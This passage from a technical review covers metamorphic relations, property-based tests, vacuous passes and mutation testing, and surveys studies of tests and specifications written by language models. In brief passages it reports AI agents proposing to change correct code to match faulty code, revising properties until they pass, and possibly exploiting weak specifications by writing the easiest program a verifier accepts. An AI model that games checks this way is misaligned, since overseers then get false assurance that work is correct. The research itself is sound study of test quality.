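Three practitioners at Siemens rated 50 relations that GPT-4 had derived from technical documents about the company's simulation software. Some relations had two raters, so there were 64 ratings in total. The practitioners found the relation easy to understand in 77% of the ratings, relevant to testing in 64%, and helpful for identifying expected outputs in only 28%. One commented that most relations were correct but too generic to lead to suitable tests.

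Shin and colleagues assessed the code separately, using ten existing relations for the security of a web application that GPT-3.5 had translated into code. They judged 107 of the 136 statements correct, leaving about three faulty statements per relation. In five places, the code called an invented function to check whether a user was authorised instead of comparing the outputs of the two runs. Such a function would need the right answer in advance, which a metamorphic relation is supposed to avoid. The models are old, and the study did not test whether the relations found any bugs.

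### Adding relations to fuzz drivers

Fuzzers test a library through a fuzz driver, a short program that passes generated inputs to the library's functions. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) inspected 1,068 drivers from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Almost two-thirds relied on crashes alone to reveal bugs, and only 18.9% checked the library's own behaviour.

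The researchers chose ten C and C++ libraries, with one driver each, and used GLM-4-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 to add metamorphic checks:

1. A model reads the library's documentation and source code and proposes relations.
2. Two of the researchers review each relation and keep it only if both consider it applicable.
3. The model builds the relation into the driver as an assertion, using any compiler errors to correct its code.
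4. The system fuzzes the new driver for five minutes. It discards the driver if more than 0.01% of runs crash or if the driver reaches less than a tenth of the code that the original reached.
5. The remaining drivers run for three hours.

The models proposed 3,475 relations, of which 2,685 (77.3%) remained after deduplication and manual review. The share ranged from 71.1% for GLM-4-Plus to 82.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Turning the relations into working checks was harder. Of 12,351 new drivers, 10,607 compiled and 6,228 (50.4%) also passed the five-minute trial. Nearly all the drivers that failed the trial crashed too often, which Qian and colleagues take as a sign of false alarms.

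With newly generated code, the same rule could discard a test that would have found a bug. The faulty quicksort would fail such a test on far more than 0.01% of the inputs most generators produce.

In the three-hour runs, the new drivers produced 1,528 distinct crashes, of which 1,466 were failed assertions and 62 were memory errors. The ten original drivers produced two, but they had far less total running time because there were fewer of them. Qian and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,528 crashes were real bugs, so we can't judge from this count how well the relations work.

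The one case described in detail was a false alarm. The relation was that adding spaces, tabs and blank lines to the end of a file in YAML, a common format for settings, should not change how the library Libyaml reads it. The driver crashed 141 times, always on the same assertion. But whitespace matters in some YAML text blocks, and if the file ends with such a block and no line break, the added characters can become part of the text. Both reviewers had accepted the relation. ChatGPT then added a precondition that the file must end with a line break, but the revised driver crashed 162 times, and false alarms persisted.

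Even the example that showed the models how to write a check needs a precondition. In it, adding an attribute to an XML element should increase the number of attributes by one, but this is true only if the element has no attribute of that name yet, because XML doesn't allow duplicates. The manual review therefore gives an upper estimate of how many relations are sound, which fits Kaufman and Murali's finding that programmers recognised only about half of incorrect assertions.

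### Relations with proofs

In some fields, theorems supply relations, so nobody has to judge whether they are plausible. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses optimisation theory to check generated code that formulates planning problems. A language model reads a description of the problem and writes a formulation, which lists the quantities to choose, the total to minimise or maximise, and the constraints. A separate program, the solver, then finds the best plan. If the formulation is wrong, the solver still works correctly, but it solves a different problem from the one described.

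Suppose a charity must deliver at least 100 boxes. A van carries 10 boxes for €30 a trip and can make up to 10 trips. A truck carries 20 boxes for €50 and can make up to 4. With $v$ van trips and $t$ truck trips, the formulation is

$$\text{minimise } 30v + 50t \quad\text{subject to}\quad 10v + 20t \ge 100,\quad 0 \le v \le 10,\quad 0 \le t \le 4.$$

The best plan, four truck trips and two van trips, costs €260. A tester who doesn't know this can still alter the numbers, solve again and check how the lowest cost changes.

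| Change | Required response | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a capacity | Cost does not rise | 5 truck trips allowed: €250 |
| Raise a requirement | Cost does not fall | 120 boxes: €320 |
| Set all requirements to zero | Cost is zero | €0 |
| Make one option extremely expensive | Same cost as forbidding it | No trucks: €300 |
| Raise a requirement beyond all capacity | No solution | 1,000 boxes, but room for only 180 |
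| Swap all the numbers of two interchangeable options | Cost stays the same | €260 |

Most of these relations have short proofs. Raising a capacity leaves every old plan available, so the best plan can't get worse. Swapping all of the van's numbers with the truck's only exchanges their names, so it can't affect the cost.

A formulation that mixes up two numbers often breaks a metamorphic relation, such as the rule that extra capacity can't raise the cost. Suppose a problem requires 100 boxes and allows 4 truck trips, but the formulation requires 4 boxes and allows 100 trips. The cost comes out at €10, because the formulation counts a fraction of a trip at a fraction of the price. When the tester raises the truck limit from 4 to 40, the formulation requires 40 boxes instead of 4, and the cost rises to €100.

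Another relation comes from duality, the theory that pairs each problem of this kind with a second problem that has the same optimal value. In the paired problem, the number of boxes $b$ affects only the total to maximise. It follows that the lowest cost is the largest of several straight-line functions of $b$, here

$$\mathrm{cost}(b) = \max(2.5b,\; 3b - 40) \quad\text{for } 0 \le b \le 180.$$

The charity pays €2.50 a box until the trucks are full at 80 boxes, and €3 a box after that. The cost graph never bends downwards, so the cost halfway between two requirements can't exceed the average of their costs. For example, 60 boxes cost €150 and 100 boxes cost €260, an average of €205, while 80 boxes cost €200.

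This relation becomes false if trips must be whole numbers. Delivering 0, 10 and 20 boxes then costs €0, €30 and €50, and 30 is more than 25. Li and Hai therefore check it only on a version of the formulation that allows fractions.

They also prove that a similar-looking relation fails for problems that maximise profit, because setting a product's profit to zero is not the same as forbidding the product. If a shop can sell one ink cartridge for each printer it sells, it should still sell printers at no profit so that it can sell cartridges. A model could easily propose the invalid relation by analogy with the valid one about expensive options.

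### How many faults the relations catch

Li and Hai tested the relations on 326 correct formulations of short word problems from NL4OPT, a benchmark for this task, and none failed. In their comparison, an earlier method wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same formulations. That method cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and reports a missing constraint if the optimal value changes by less than 5%. If a depot has room for 200,000 boxes, for example, cutting its capacity to 200 doesn't affect a plan for 100 boxes, so the method would wrongly report a missing constraint.

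The researchers then planted 6,947 single faults. Some relations have preconditions, for example that the problem can be solved without trucks. The table shows how many faults the relations caught when the tester could check the preconditions on a correct reference formulation, and how many they caught when the tester had only the faulty formulation.

| Fault | With a reference | Without one |
|---|---|---|
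| Minimises instead of maximises, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Limit fixed in the code, so changes have no effect | 60.8% | 37.5% |
| Term missing from the total | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Coefficient fixed in the code | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
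| Rates of two options swapped | 27.1% | 26.8% |
| Whole total doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unnecessary constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Overall, detection fell from 44.5% with a reference to 29.2% without one, and only the figures without a reference apply to a new task. But the relations can catch faults that a test against a correct expected output misses. Of the 5,545 faulty formulations left after excluding the last two rows and the faults that made one number too large, 1,321 gave the right optimal value on the original numbers, so an example-based test would pass them. With a reference, the relations caught 40.4% of these.

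### What the relations cannot reveal

The two rows of zeros follow from theorems. If a formulation multiplies the total by a positive number, all costs change in proportion, and every relation in the set still holds. Li and Hai consider this harmless because the best plan stays the same. But if the task asks for the cost itself, the answer is wrong, just as it is for the program that doubles every distance.

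Tests also miss an extra constraint if it never affects the answer in any variant they try. If the charity's formulation contained an invented limit of 500 trips in total, tests that keep the vehicle limits near 10 and 4 would not detect it. More extreme variants can expose some of these constraints, but any fixed set of tests can still miss others.

An error in a single number can pass every test that changes one number at a time. Suppose the formulation multiplies the given price of a van trip by ten, so it charges €300 instead of €30. Raising the price still raises the cost, and a very high price still has the same effect as forbidding vans. Swapping all the numbers of the van and the truck exposes the error, because the lowest cost drops from €800 to €300 when it should stay the same. The swap works only if the problem contains two options with the same kinds of numbers and constraints.

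Missing constraints matter most in practice. Without a reference, the tester can examine only the constraints in the formulation and has no reason to expect another. In one example, a bakery chain chooses which depots to operate. Li and Hai deleted the constraint that one depot can ship only if it is open, and only up to its capacity. The lowest cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150, and no metamorphic relation failed.

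Some relations are also true but nearly useless for finding mistakes in a formulation. Finding the shortest route is an optimisation problem, and the scaling relation is a case of the general rule that multiplying the total by $k$ multiplies its optimal value by $k$. The rule holds for any formulation of this kind, including a wrong one, but Li and Hai use it to catch errors in the code that runs the solver.

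### When the proof starts from a false premise

The proofs also assume that the tester knows each number's role, for example that 100 is a requirement and 4 is a capacity. For a new problem, a language model has to read these roles from the description. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, extract the roles and write eight formulations for each NL4OPT problem. Of the 562 formulations with the right optimal value, 155 failed a relation.

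The researchers examined all 155 failures, using a language model for a first pass and then reviewing part of its work by hand. In 5 cases, the failed relation exposed a real misuse of a number. Another 31 formulations were wrong in some other way. The remaining 119 matched the description, and the relation failed because the model had assigned a wrong role, such as labelling the boxes per trip as a requirement. So about three-quarters of the failures were false alarms, even though every relation was a theorem.

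Li and Hai reduced the problem by skipping a relation when a number's supposed role doesn't match its place in the formulation. This cut failures among formulations with the right optimal value from 155 to 13, but the relations then caught 15.9% of wrong formulations, down from 27.6%.

Asking a stronger language model finds more faults than the metamorphic relations do. On a sample of 132 faulty and 60 correct formulations, DeepSeek-V4-flash identified 91.7% of the faulty ones but also rejected 20.0% of the correct ones. The relations caught 47.7% of the faulty ones and rejected none of the correct ones, although Li and Hai had picked the correct ones from formulations that passed. Checking the relations takes only about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per formulation, and a failure identifies the number and the rule involved.

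### Comparing programs from reworded prompts

Wang and Zhu's method, metamorphic prompt testing, uses one relation for every task instead of finding a new one each time. The relation is that a language model given descriptions with the same meaning should write programs with the same behaviour. The model rewords the task description several times, leaving the function's name, types and examples unchanged, and writes a program from each version. A fuzzer then generates up to 20 inputs for the original program. The method reports an error if more than half of the other programs give a different output from the original on at least one input.

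On HumanEval, 24 of GPT-4's 164 programs were wrong. With five rewordings, the method caught 18 of them and wrongly flagged 12 of the 140 correct programs, a false-alarm rate of 8.6%. Seven rewordings caught no more wrong programs and raised the false-alarm rate to 11.4%.

A false alarm can arise when most of the other programs are wrong, or when the task leaves some behaviour unspecified and correct programs handle it differently. A mistake can also go undetected when the programs share it. Zheng and colleagues describe the same weakness in methods that detect a model's false statements by rewording the question, since the model may repeat the false statement each time.

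If a model treats sorting as removing duplicates, for instance, every rewording may produce a program with that mistake, and the method won't detect it. The earlier relation about appending a copy of an element would reject all of these programs, because it depends on what sorting means, not on what the other programs do.

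## When does a property pass without testing anything?

A property that can't fail is harder to notice than an unsound one, which someone will probably catch when it rejects a correct program. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) defines such a vacuous pass as acceptance by a check whose intended comparison was missing, bypassed or never really made. A pass on a weak property is different, because the test does make its comparison but accepts too many outputs.

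### Comparisons that never happen

A precondition can throw away nearly every input. This test checks a function that inserts a number into an ordered list:

```python
@given(integers(), lists(integers(), min_size=10, max_size=10, unique=True))
def test_insert(n, items):
    assume(items == sorted(items))      # discard the input if this is false
    result = insert(n, items)
    assert result == sorted(result)
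```

If every order is equally likely, a list of ten distinct numbers is sorted on average once in 3,628,800 (10!) draws, so the assertion almost never runs. The number of discarded inputs shows the problem. QuickCheck gives up at its limit of 1,000 candidates and reports how many tests it completed, which here would almost certainly be none. Hypothesis has health checks that stop a test with an error if, for instance, it discards too many of its early draws. The `suppress_health_check` setting turns these checks off, so it's worth searching model-written tests for it.

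A less extreme version of the problem gets past the discard limit. Suppose the generator picks a length from 0 to 10, each equally likely. A list of $n$ distinct numbers is in order with probability $1/n!$, so the share of draws that meet the precondition is

$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{n=0}^{10}\frac{1}{n!} \approx \frac{e}{11} \approx 25\%.$$

QuickCheck generates about 400 candidates to complete 100 tests, then reports a pass. But 74% of the lists it used have one element or none, and only about 2% have four or more. To see this, the tester has to classify the inputs. QuickCheck's `classify` function labels inputs that meet a condition, such as being empty, and `collect` tallies a value, such as the length. The test report then includes the percentages. Hypothesis has a similar function, `event`. The tester can fix the problem by generating ordered lists directly, which in Hypothesis is `lists(integers()).map(sorted)`.

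A generator can also leave out the hard cases from the start:

```python
@given(lists(integers(), unique=True))
def test_sorting(items):
    assert Counter(quicksort(items)) == Counter(items)
```

The quicksort that drops duplicates passes this test on every list, because no generated list contains a duplicate. The test can still catch other bugs, so it is vacuous only for lists with repeats. A label for such lists would show that they make up 0% of the inputs, but the tester has to think of that label. Measuring coverage, meaning which parts of the program run, doesn't require the tester to guess what is missing. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, for example, coverage showed that the agent's tests missed parts of the compilers that a fuzzer reached. Coverage wouldn't help with the quicksort, though, because lists without repeats already run every line.

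Sometimes the inputs are fine but the test never gets to its assertion:

```python
@given(lists(text()), text())
def test_search(records, word):
    for record in search(records, word):
        assert word in record
```

A search function that always returns an empty list passes, because the loop has nothing to go through. Canedo notes that researchers call a test with an unexecuted assertion a "rotten green test", and that existing tools find such tests by recording which assertions run. Hill cites the same fault in cosign, a deployed tool that verifies signed statements about software. When asked for one type of statement, cosign could report success if it found no statement of that type but a valid signature on another type. In the search example, the tester could add a record that contains the word and require the search to find it.

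An assertion can also run and fail without anyone finding out:

```python
try:
    assert decode(encode(value)) == value
except Exception:
    pass
```

In Python, a failed assertion raises an ordinary exception, which this code catches. Maaz and colleagues' agent made this mistake in the dateutil report. A safer test catches only the specific error that an invalid input should cause and keeps the assertion outside the `try` block.

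Replacing the assertion with `assert False` and rerunning the test exposes an impossible precondition, an empty loop or a caught exception. If the test still passes, either the assertion never runs or something suppresses its failure.

This experiment doesn't work for a tolerance that is too wide, because it removes the faulty comparison. An example is a test of a program that estimates probabilities:

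```python
assert abs(estimate - true_probability) <= 1
```

If a test compares an estimated probability with the true one and has a tolerance of 1 or more, any valid probability passes, because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The tester can expose this by trying the worst possible estimate, such as 0 for an event that is certain to happen. In practice, excess tolerance is usually less obvious. A test in Canedo's air traffic control simulator allowed an aircraft several minutes more than it needed to fly a loop, and four mutants that changed the loop's timing survived.

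### Vacuity in model checking

Changing part of a check to see if the verdict changes is an established technique in model checking, where a program works through a design's possible behaviours to determine whether a formula always holds. A formula can hold for an uninteresting reason. The standard example is the rule that every request is eventually acknowledged, which is true of any system that never sends a request.

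Beer and colleagues introduced vacuity detection to find such formulas. Hill quotes their report on hardware verification at IBM, where typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first runs on a design. Trivial validity always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the model of the design's surroundings).

The method replaces a part of the formula and checks it again. For a property with a precondition, one such replacement turns $pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$ into

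$$pre(x) \Rightarrow \text{false}.$$

If this still holds for every $x$, no input meets the precondition, and the original property passed regardless of $P$. Replacing an assertion with `assert False` makes the same check on a sample of inputs.

The 20% figure is for formulas about hardware, so it can't be used to estimate how often a language model's properties are vacuous. But it shows that a pass can need investigation even when specialists write the checks. Detectors also need testing, since Hill's own measuring tools reported success seven times while measuring nothing. Four of them were supposed to detect this very problem, and one gave a perfect score. Running a detector on a property known to be vacuous would be a sensible first test.

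### Expected values that move with the fault

A test can run its comparison on every input and still be unable to detect a fault. The simplest case is `assert quicksort(items) == quicksort(items)`, which compares the program with itself. Canedo found a less obvious version in the simulator.

An aircraft waiting to land flies a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped loop that is twice as wide as the radius of the aircraft's turns. The test measured the width of the simulated loop and allowed an error of 6%. In Python, with clearer names, it reads:

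```python
expected = 2 * turn_radius(aircraft.speed)
assert 0.94 * expected <= measured_width <= 1.06 * expected
```

The test takes both the function `turn_radius` and the aircraft's speed from the code under test. Suppose a fault in a table of speeds makes the aircraft fly at 200 knots instead of 230. At a fixed bank angle, the turn radius is proportional to the square of the speed, so the loop shrinks to $(200/230)^2$, or 76%, of its correct width. A loop that should be 4 miles wide is about 3 miles wide, far outside the permitted error. But the test also calculates the expected width from the faulty speed, so the expected width is also about 3 miles and the test passes.

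In general, let $m$ be the measured value and $e$ the expected one. If a fault multiplies both by $k$, then

$$\frac{km}{ke} = \frac{m}{e},$$

and a test that depends on this ratio can't detect the fault on any input.

Canedo uses "anchoring" to mean where the values in a comparison come from. A test is state-anchored if a value it relies on flows from the code under test, directly or through other code. It is specification-anchored if it builds its expectation from values fixed outside that code, such as published flight procedures. The tested code can influence the verdict through four channels. Canedo closed the ones that were open in the holding-pattern tests one after another, using the same 46 mutants and the same random inputs each time. The table shows how many additional mutants the tests detected.

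| Channel | In the holding-pattern tests | Mutants gained |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Width calculated with the simulator's own radius function | 1 |
| Width of the tolerance | Fixed at 6% in the test, so already safe | n/a |
| Conditioning variable, at which the test evaluates the expected value | Aircraft's actual speed | 8 |
| Generator, which sets up the scenario | Starting position based on the simulator's radius function | 0 |

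The number of detected mutants rose from 12 to 21. Eight of the nine gains came from replacing the aircraft's actual speed with the published speed for its altitude, without adding an assertion. Canedo also tried keeping the actual speed and adding a separate test for it, which detected the same eight mutants. Making both changes gained nothing more, as one would expect if the faulty speed was the only thing hiding those eight mutants.

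Detecting eight mutants is less impressive than it sounds, because the same three tests detect all eight and six of the mutants are on one line of code. Canedo therefore describes them as one symptom counted eight ways. The simulator's example-based tests had already caught seven.

Canedo then did the reverse and weakened an effective test. The simulator decides whether an aircraft is eligible for a landing approach. This signal can flicker, so a controller ignores interruptions shorter than four seconds. The original test counted the seconds itself and compared the count with a constant from outside the mutated code. Canedo changed it to read the controller's own timer, which a reviewer might well consider tidier. The number of mutants detected fell from 18 of 19 to 14. One of the four that were no longer detected altered the line that advances the timer. If the timer never reaches four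 seconds, the aircraft stays eligible indefinitely, and a test that reads the same timer passes.

An independent model of the controller, run alongside the real one, detected the same 18 mutants as the healthy test. So in this case expected values that the fault couldn't change were enough, and the tester didn't need a second implementation.

Vacuity detection misses this defect because the test is not vacuous by the definitions used in model checking. The assertion runs on every input, and replacing either side of the comparison with something false makes the test fail. Metrics that record which code influences an assertion also miss the defect, because the faulty code influences both sides of the comparison.

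Tracing each value in an assertion back to its source does work, and Canedo estimates that it takes minutes per test suite. A similar published rule requires an expected value to be a constant that the test doesn't compute. This wrongly excludes the repaired holding-pattern test, which computes the width from published speeds and limits. The rule discourages duplicated calculations, which do add maintenance work, but a calculation in the test is safe if its numbers come from outside the tested code.

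Canedo found six cases of state anchoring in three of the simulator's 12 property suites. Two of these cases accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants that the repairs recovered. In both, the fault changed the measured and expected values together. The other four mostly fed comparisons that were already loose or that other tests covered.

Read literally, the definition also includes metamorphic relations, since the program supplies the outputs on both sides. The program that doubles every distance passes the scaling test through the same cancellation, because it doubles both answers. A relation can still detect faults that affect its two runs differently. The property-based tests of the simulator's angle calculations, which include 12 metamorphic properties, detected 40 of 50 mutants.

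Logs can hide a fault in the same way. Canedo added a property that two aircraft on a collision course must receive opposite instructions, one to climb and the other to descend. The deployed simulator failed it because, after assigning the instructions, it told any aircraft on final approach to climb, even if that applied to both. The logs had shown opposite instructions in all 147 cases, but they contained the instructions from before that step.

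The cancellation is simple algebra and doesn't depend on who wrote the code. But the study covers only one simulator and one author, so it can't establish how common such tests are elsewhere or how many bugs they hide.

### Tests written from faulty code

A model can also bring a fault into a test by reading the program before writing the test. If it reads the faulty quicksort, for example, it may conclude that sorting is supposed to remove repeats:

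```python
assert len(result) == len(set(items))
```

The expected value in this assertion comes from the program, even though the assertion doesn't call the program to calculate it. A correct quicksort fails this assertion, whereas both correct and faulty code pass the holding-pattern test.

Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much reading the code affects how well a model's example-based tests detect faults. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for tasks in three benchmarks, leaving out faults that were easy to detect, and then had the models write tests. The tests detected 25% of the faults when the model saw only the task description, but about 14% when it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program.

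In a separate comparison, giving the model the code along with the task lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average. When the model had the code, adding the task description raised detection by only 1.9 points. Asking the model to reason step by step or verify its tests didn't remove the effect.

The problem seems to be in the expected outputs. Tests written from the task alone often included fewer inputs that made the faulty program misbehave, yet they detected more faults. The tests written with the code in view must therefore have triggered wrong behaviour and either treated it as correct or checked for a different wrong result. Line coverage was similar either way, so it didn't reveal the problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise cautions that coverage of buggy code doesn't necessarily indicate whether the tests will detect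 the bug.

A summary of the code cannot replace the task description. When the models summarised the program before writing tests, detection was 15.5 points lower than with the task alone. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) makes the same point about documentation that a model generates from code, since it is still derived from that code.

Some test generators make the problem worse by how they select tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* planted faults in 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one, while 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. In one case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, and the model wrote a test requiring the function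 to raise an error when called with its defaults.

Generators of this kind normally keep a test only if it passes on the code they were given. If that code is faulty, this rule discards every test that reveals the fault. It keeps tests that can't distinguish the faulty code from the correct code and tests that require the faulty behaviour. The researchers found the revealing tests only because they kept some that a generator would normally discard. An agent that revises a property until it passes applies the same rule.

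These studies used example-based tests, but *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of writing properties for 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One agent derived its properties from the code alone. The other had to write properties from the requirements before opening the code, and could then use the code to look for revealing inputs and add more properties. The researchers imposed this order because, in early trials, agents that had both sources still wrote tests closely tied to the code.

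Both agents ran on Claude Opus 5. Together they found 169 candidate bugs, including 70 that both found. The agent that started from the requirements found another 56, and the agent that used only the code found another 43.

A property derived only from code can miss a departure from the requirements. In one chat application, the requirements allowed a member with permission to remove others to remove someone of equal rank. The program implemented this rule twice, once for displaying the button and once for the removal, and only the removal was correct. One agent used only the code and tested whether the two implementations agreed. The test correctly failed, but the agent then proposed changing the correct implementation to match the faulty one. If both had contained the same mistake, the test would have passed. The other agent compared the removal with the requirements first, so it correctly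 identified the button's implementation as faulty.

Reading the code is still useful. In an events application, the registration form checked a username as typed, but the program stored a standardised version of it, so some people couldn't log in with the name they had chosen. The requirements didn't mention standardising usernames, and only the agent that worked from the code found the bug. In another experiment, an agent that had to choose its properties before seeing the code found fewer candidate bugs than one that derived them from the code.

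The bug counts are less certain than those from planted faults because a third agent, also running on Claude Opus 5, judged which failures were real bugs. The researchers checked only 25 of the bugs by hand and found all 25 valid. The two agents also had different instructions, so the source of the properties may not explain the whole difference.

A model that writes tests without seeing the code still needs a description of what the program should do. Haeri and Ghelichi hid the code from all of their test writers. A model that received a full specification caught 27 of 30 bugs, but one that had only a brief request and planned its tests first caught 2. Property-based tests written without the specification caught 28, but they also enforced requirements that the model had invented.

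Even a good specification may not be enough for tests to detect faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults, although the models had explicit specifications and inputs that triggered those faults. One likely reason for the gap between this result and Haeri and Ghelichi's is that they mostly studied missing checks for cases that their specifications listed, such as invalid inputs. A model can turn each listed case directly into a test, whereas in other tasks it still has to work out the correct result.

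## How are true but weak properties found and strengthened?

A property can accept wrong programs even if it is sound, runs its comparison on every input and takes its expected values from the task description. The direct way to check for this is to test the property on programs known to be wrong and see which ones pass.

Three wrong sorting functions serve as examples. One always returns an empty list, one returns its input unchanged, and one is the quicksort that drops duplicates. The table applies to a generator that draws lists both with and without repeats.

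| Property | Empty list | Input unchanged | Drops duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is in order | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| In order and as long as the input | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| In order and a rearrangement of the input | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Mutation testing turns such a table into a number. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) explains, a tester runs the tests on a program's mutants and calculates

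$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants rejected}}{\text{mutants tried}}.$$

Checking order alone scores 1/3, and adding the length check raises this to 3/3. But a program that returns a zero for every element of its input also produces an ordered list of the right length. If the tester adds this program as a fourth mutant, the score falls to 3/4, while the rearrangement rule scores 4/4. A full score therefore means only that the property rejected the mutants the tester tried. The score also depends on the generator. If no generated list contains a repeat, the length check never catches the faulty quicksort, and the score on the original three mutants is 2/3.

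Unsound properties can also score well. A test that consists of `assert False` rejects every mutant, but it also rejects every correct program, so the score is informative only for properties that accept correct code. Vikram and colleagues therefore define their "property mutation score" only for tests that are already valid and sound. To compute it, they wrap the function in code that alters its output and measure the share of these wrappers that the test rejects. They used wrappers because a small change to source code doesn't necessarily break a property of the function.

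A high score also does not make a property strong in the logical sense. *Assumptions weaken properties* (2026), from the newsletter Computer Things, treats one test as stronger than another if any system that passes the first must also pass the second. By this definition, the rearrangement rule is stronger than the length rule, although both score 3/3 on the first three mutants. A precondition weakens a property, because a program that satisfies the rule on all inputs also satisfies it on the inputs the precondition allows. Testers can therefore sometimes strengthen a property by removing a precondition and specifying what should happen in the cases it excluded, as Hughes did for insertions with equal keys.

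### Wrong programs written to pass

Traditional mutation tools make small changes by rule, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. The rules don't depend on the property being tested, and no single change would turn a quicksort into the program that returns zeros. A language model can look directly for wrong programs that the property accepts. PROBE, a system from 2026, has a validator write such programs, and each one it finds shows an error that the property must be strengthened to reject.

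Worked by hand for sorting, such a loop might go as follows:

| Property so far | Wrong program that passes | Rule to add |
|---|---|---|
| Output is in order | Returns an empty list | Output is as long as the input |
| In order, right length | Returns that many zeros | Every output value occurs in the input |
| Also contains only input values | Repeats the first element | Every input value occurs in the output |
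| Also contains all input values | Sorts the distinct values, then repeats the largest to fill the length | Each value occurs as often as in the input |

On `[1, 1, 2]`, the last program returns `[1, 2, 2]`. The last rule excludes this output and makes the three rules before it unnecessary, so a loop like this can leave a property longer than necessary.

For sorting, we can prove that the final property accepts only the correct list, so the loop is finished. For most tasks nobody has such a proof, and the loop stops when the validator fails to find another wrong program that the property accepts. The property may then be complete, or it may still accept wrong programs that the validator missed.

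*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives models a similar task for example-based tests. The model gets the problem, a correct solution and the tests, and must write a wrong program, or mutant, that passes them. It has one attempt and can't compile or run anything. A larger set of tests from EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval+ and MBPP+, identifies the mutants that pass the original tests but contain a real fault.

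Test writers can also use the surviving mutants to improve their tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. The first adds tests that run the code relevant to each fix. In the second, a model alters the correct fix, known as the gold patch, to introduce subtle faults that the original tests miss, so that new tests can target them. Yu and colleagues applied the strengthened tests to 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the benchmark's top 30 agents. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%), and the leading agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place.

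They describe all the rejected patches as wrong, which is true only if the new tests are sound. A test that depends on an incidental detail of the gold patch would also reject correct alternatives. The result combines both stages, so it doesn't show how much the mutants contributed. But it suggests that a suite can look adequate for a long time because nobody has tried hard to find a wrong program that passes it.

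### Changing the output instead of the program

A property depends only on inputs and outputs, so a tester can check it without a program under test. The tester takes an input $x$ whose correct output $\hat{y}$ is known, changes $\hat{y}$ slightly, and evaluates the property on $x$ and the changed output. If the property still holds, it is too weak.

For sorting, suppose a person has confirmed that `[3, 1, 2]` should give `[1, 2, 3]`. Changing one element of that output by 1 produces six wrong outputs, from `[0, 2, 3]` to `[1, 2, 4]`. All six are in order and have three elements, so they pass the rule about order and length, but they fail the rule that the output must be a rearrangement of the input.

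In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) apply this technique to formal specifications. A formal specification states a program's preconditions and required results in logic, so that a computer can check a proof that the program produces those results on every valid input. If the specification is too weak, an incorrect program can still have a valid proof. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be ordered, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

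Their system, LeetProof, works in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. For each pair of an input and its intended output, it runs three checks:

1. The input satisfies the precondition.
2. The specification accepts the intended output.
3. The specification accepts no other output for that input.

The last check tests whether the acceptance set contains only the intended output, $A_P(x) = \{\hat{y}\}$. LeetProof looks for a second member by drawing outputs at random and then making small changes to the intended output. It swaps true and false, adds a small amount to a number, or inserts, deletes or alters an element of a list.

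Small changes to correct outputs can expose defects that random outputs miss, because random outputs are rarely close to acceptable. In one task, a program must write a number in binary between two copies of the letters "db", so 32 becomes `db100000db`. A random string almost never begins and ends with "db", but replacing one digit of a correct answer keeps both copies, and this exposed a defect in the specification. The specification converts each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of `0`, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. The slash comes just before `0` in the character table, so it is also converted to zero, and the specification accepts `db/db` as well as `db0db`.

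That specification comes from CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs in Lean. Feng's (2026) blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that the method flagged 18 of the 104 CLEVER specifications it could convert to the required form, and 13 of 188 in a similar benchmark, VERINA. The total is 31 of 292, or 10.6%. The benchmarks' creators acknowledged the problems.

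The post describes the flagged specifications as too weak, which is true of nearly all of them. In the more detailed breakdown by Feng and colleagues, two of CLEVER's 18 cases are exceptions, since one may be a false specification and the other is a bug in a reference program. That program is meant to compute the running maximum of a list but starts from 0, so it gives wrong results whenever the first number is negative.

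One of VERINA's weak specifications is for finding the last position of a value in an ordered list, or returning -1 if the value is absent. It sets conditions for results of 0 or more and for -1, but none for -2, so a program that returns -2 for every input satisfies it. Adding one condition, that the result must be at least -1 and less than the length of the list, fixes this. Feng recommends limiting the range of every output, and warns that a model could exploit such an omission by writing the easiest program the verifier accepts.

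Random testing found the 13 VERINA problems in 9 minutes, whereas an AI prover called Aristotle took about 8 hours to compare the benchmark's specifications with newly generated ones. That comparison helped bring the total to 16, so random testing missed at least three known defects. Another option is to prove from the specification alone that `[3, 1, 2]` must give `[1, 2, 3]`. Feng reports that this works well in verification tools with strong automatic provers, such as Dafny, but that a budget covering dozens of such proofs there would cover only three or four in Lean.

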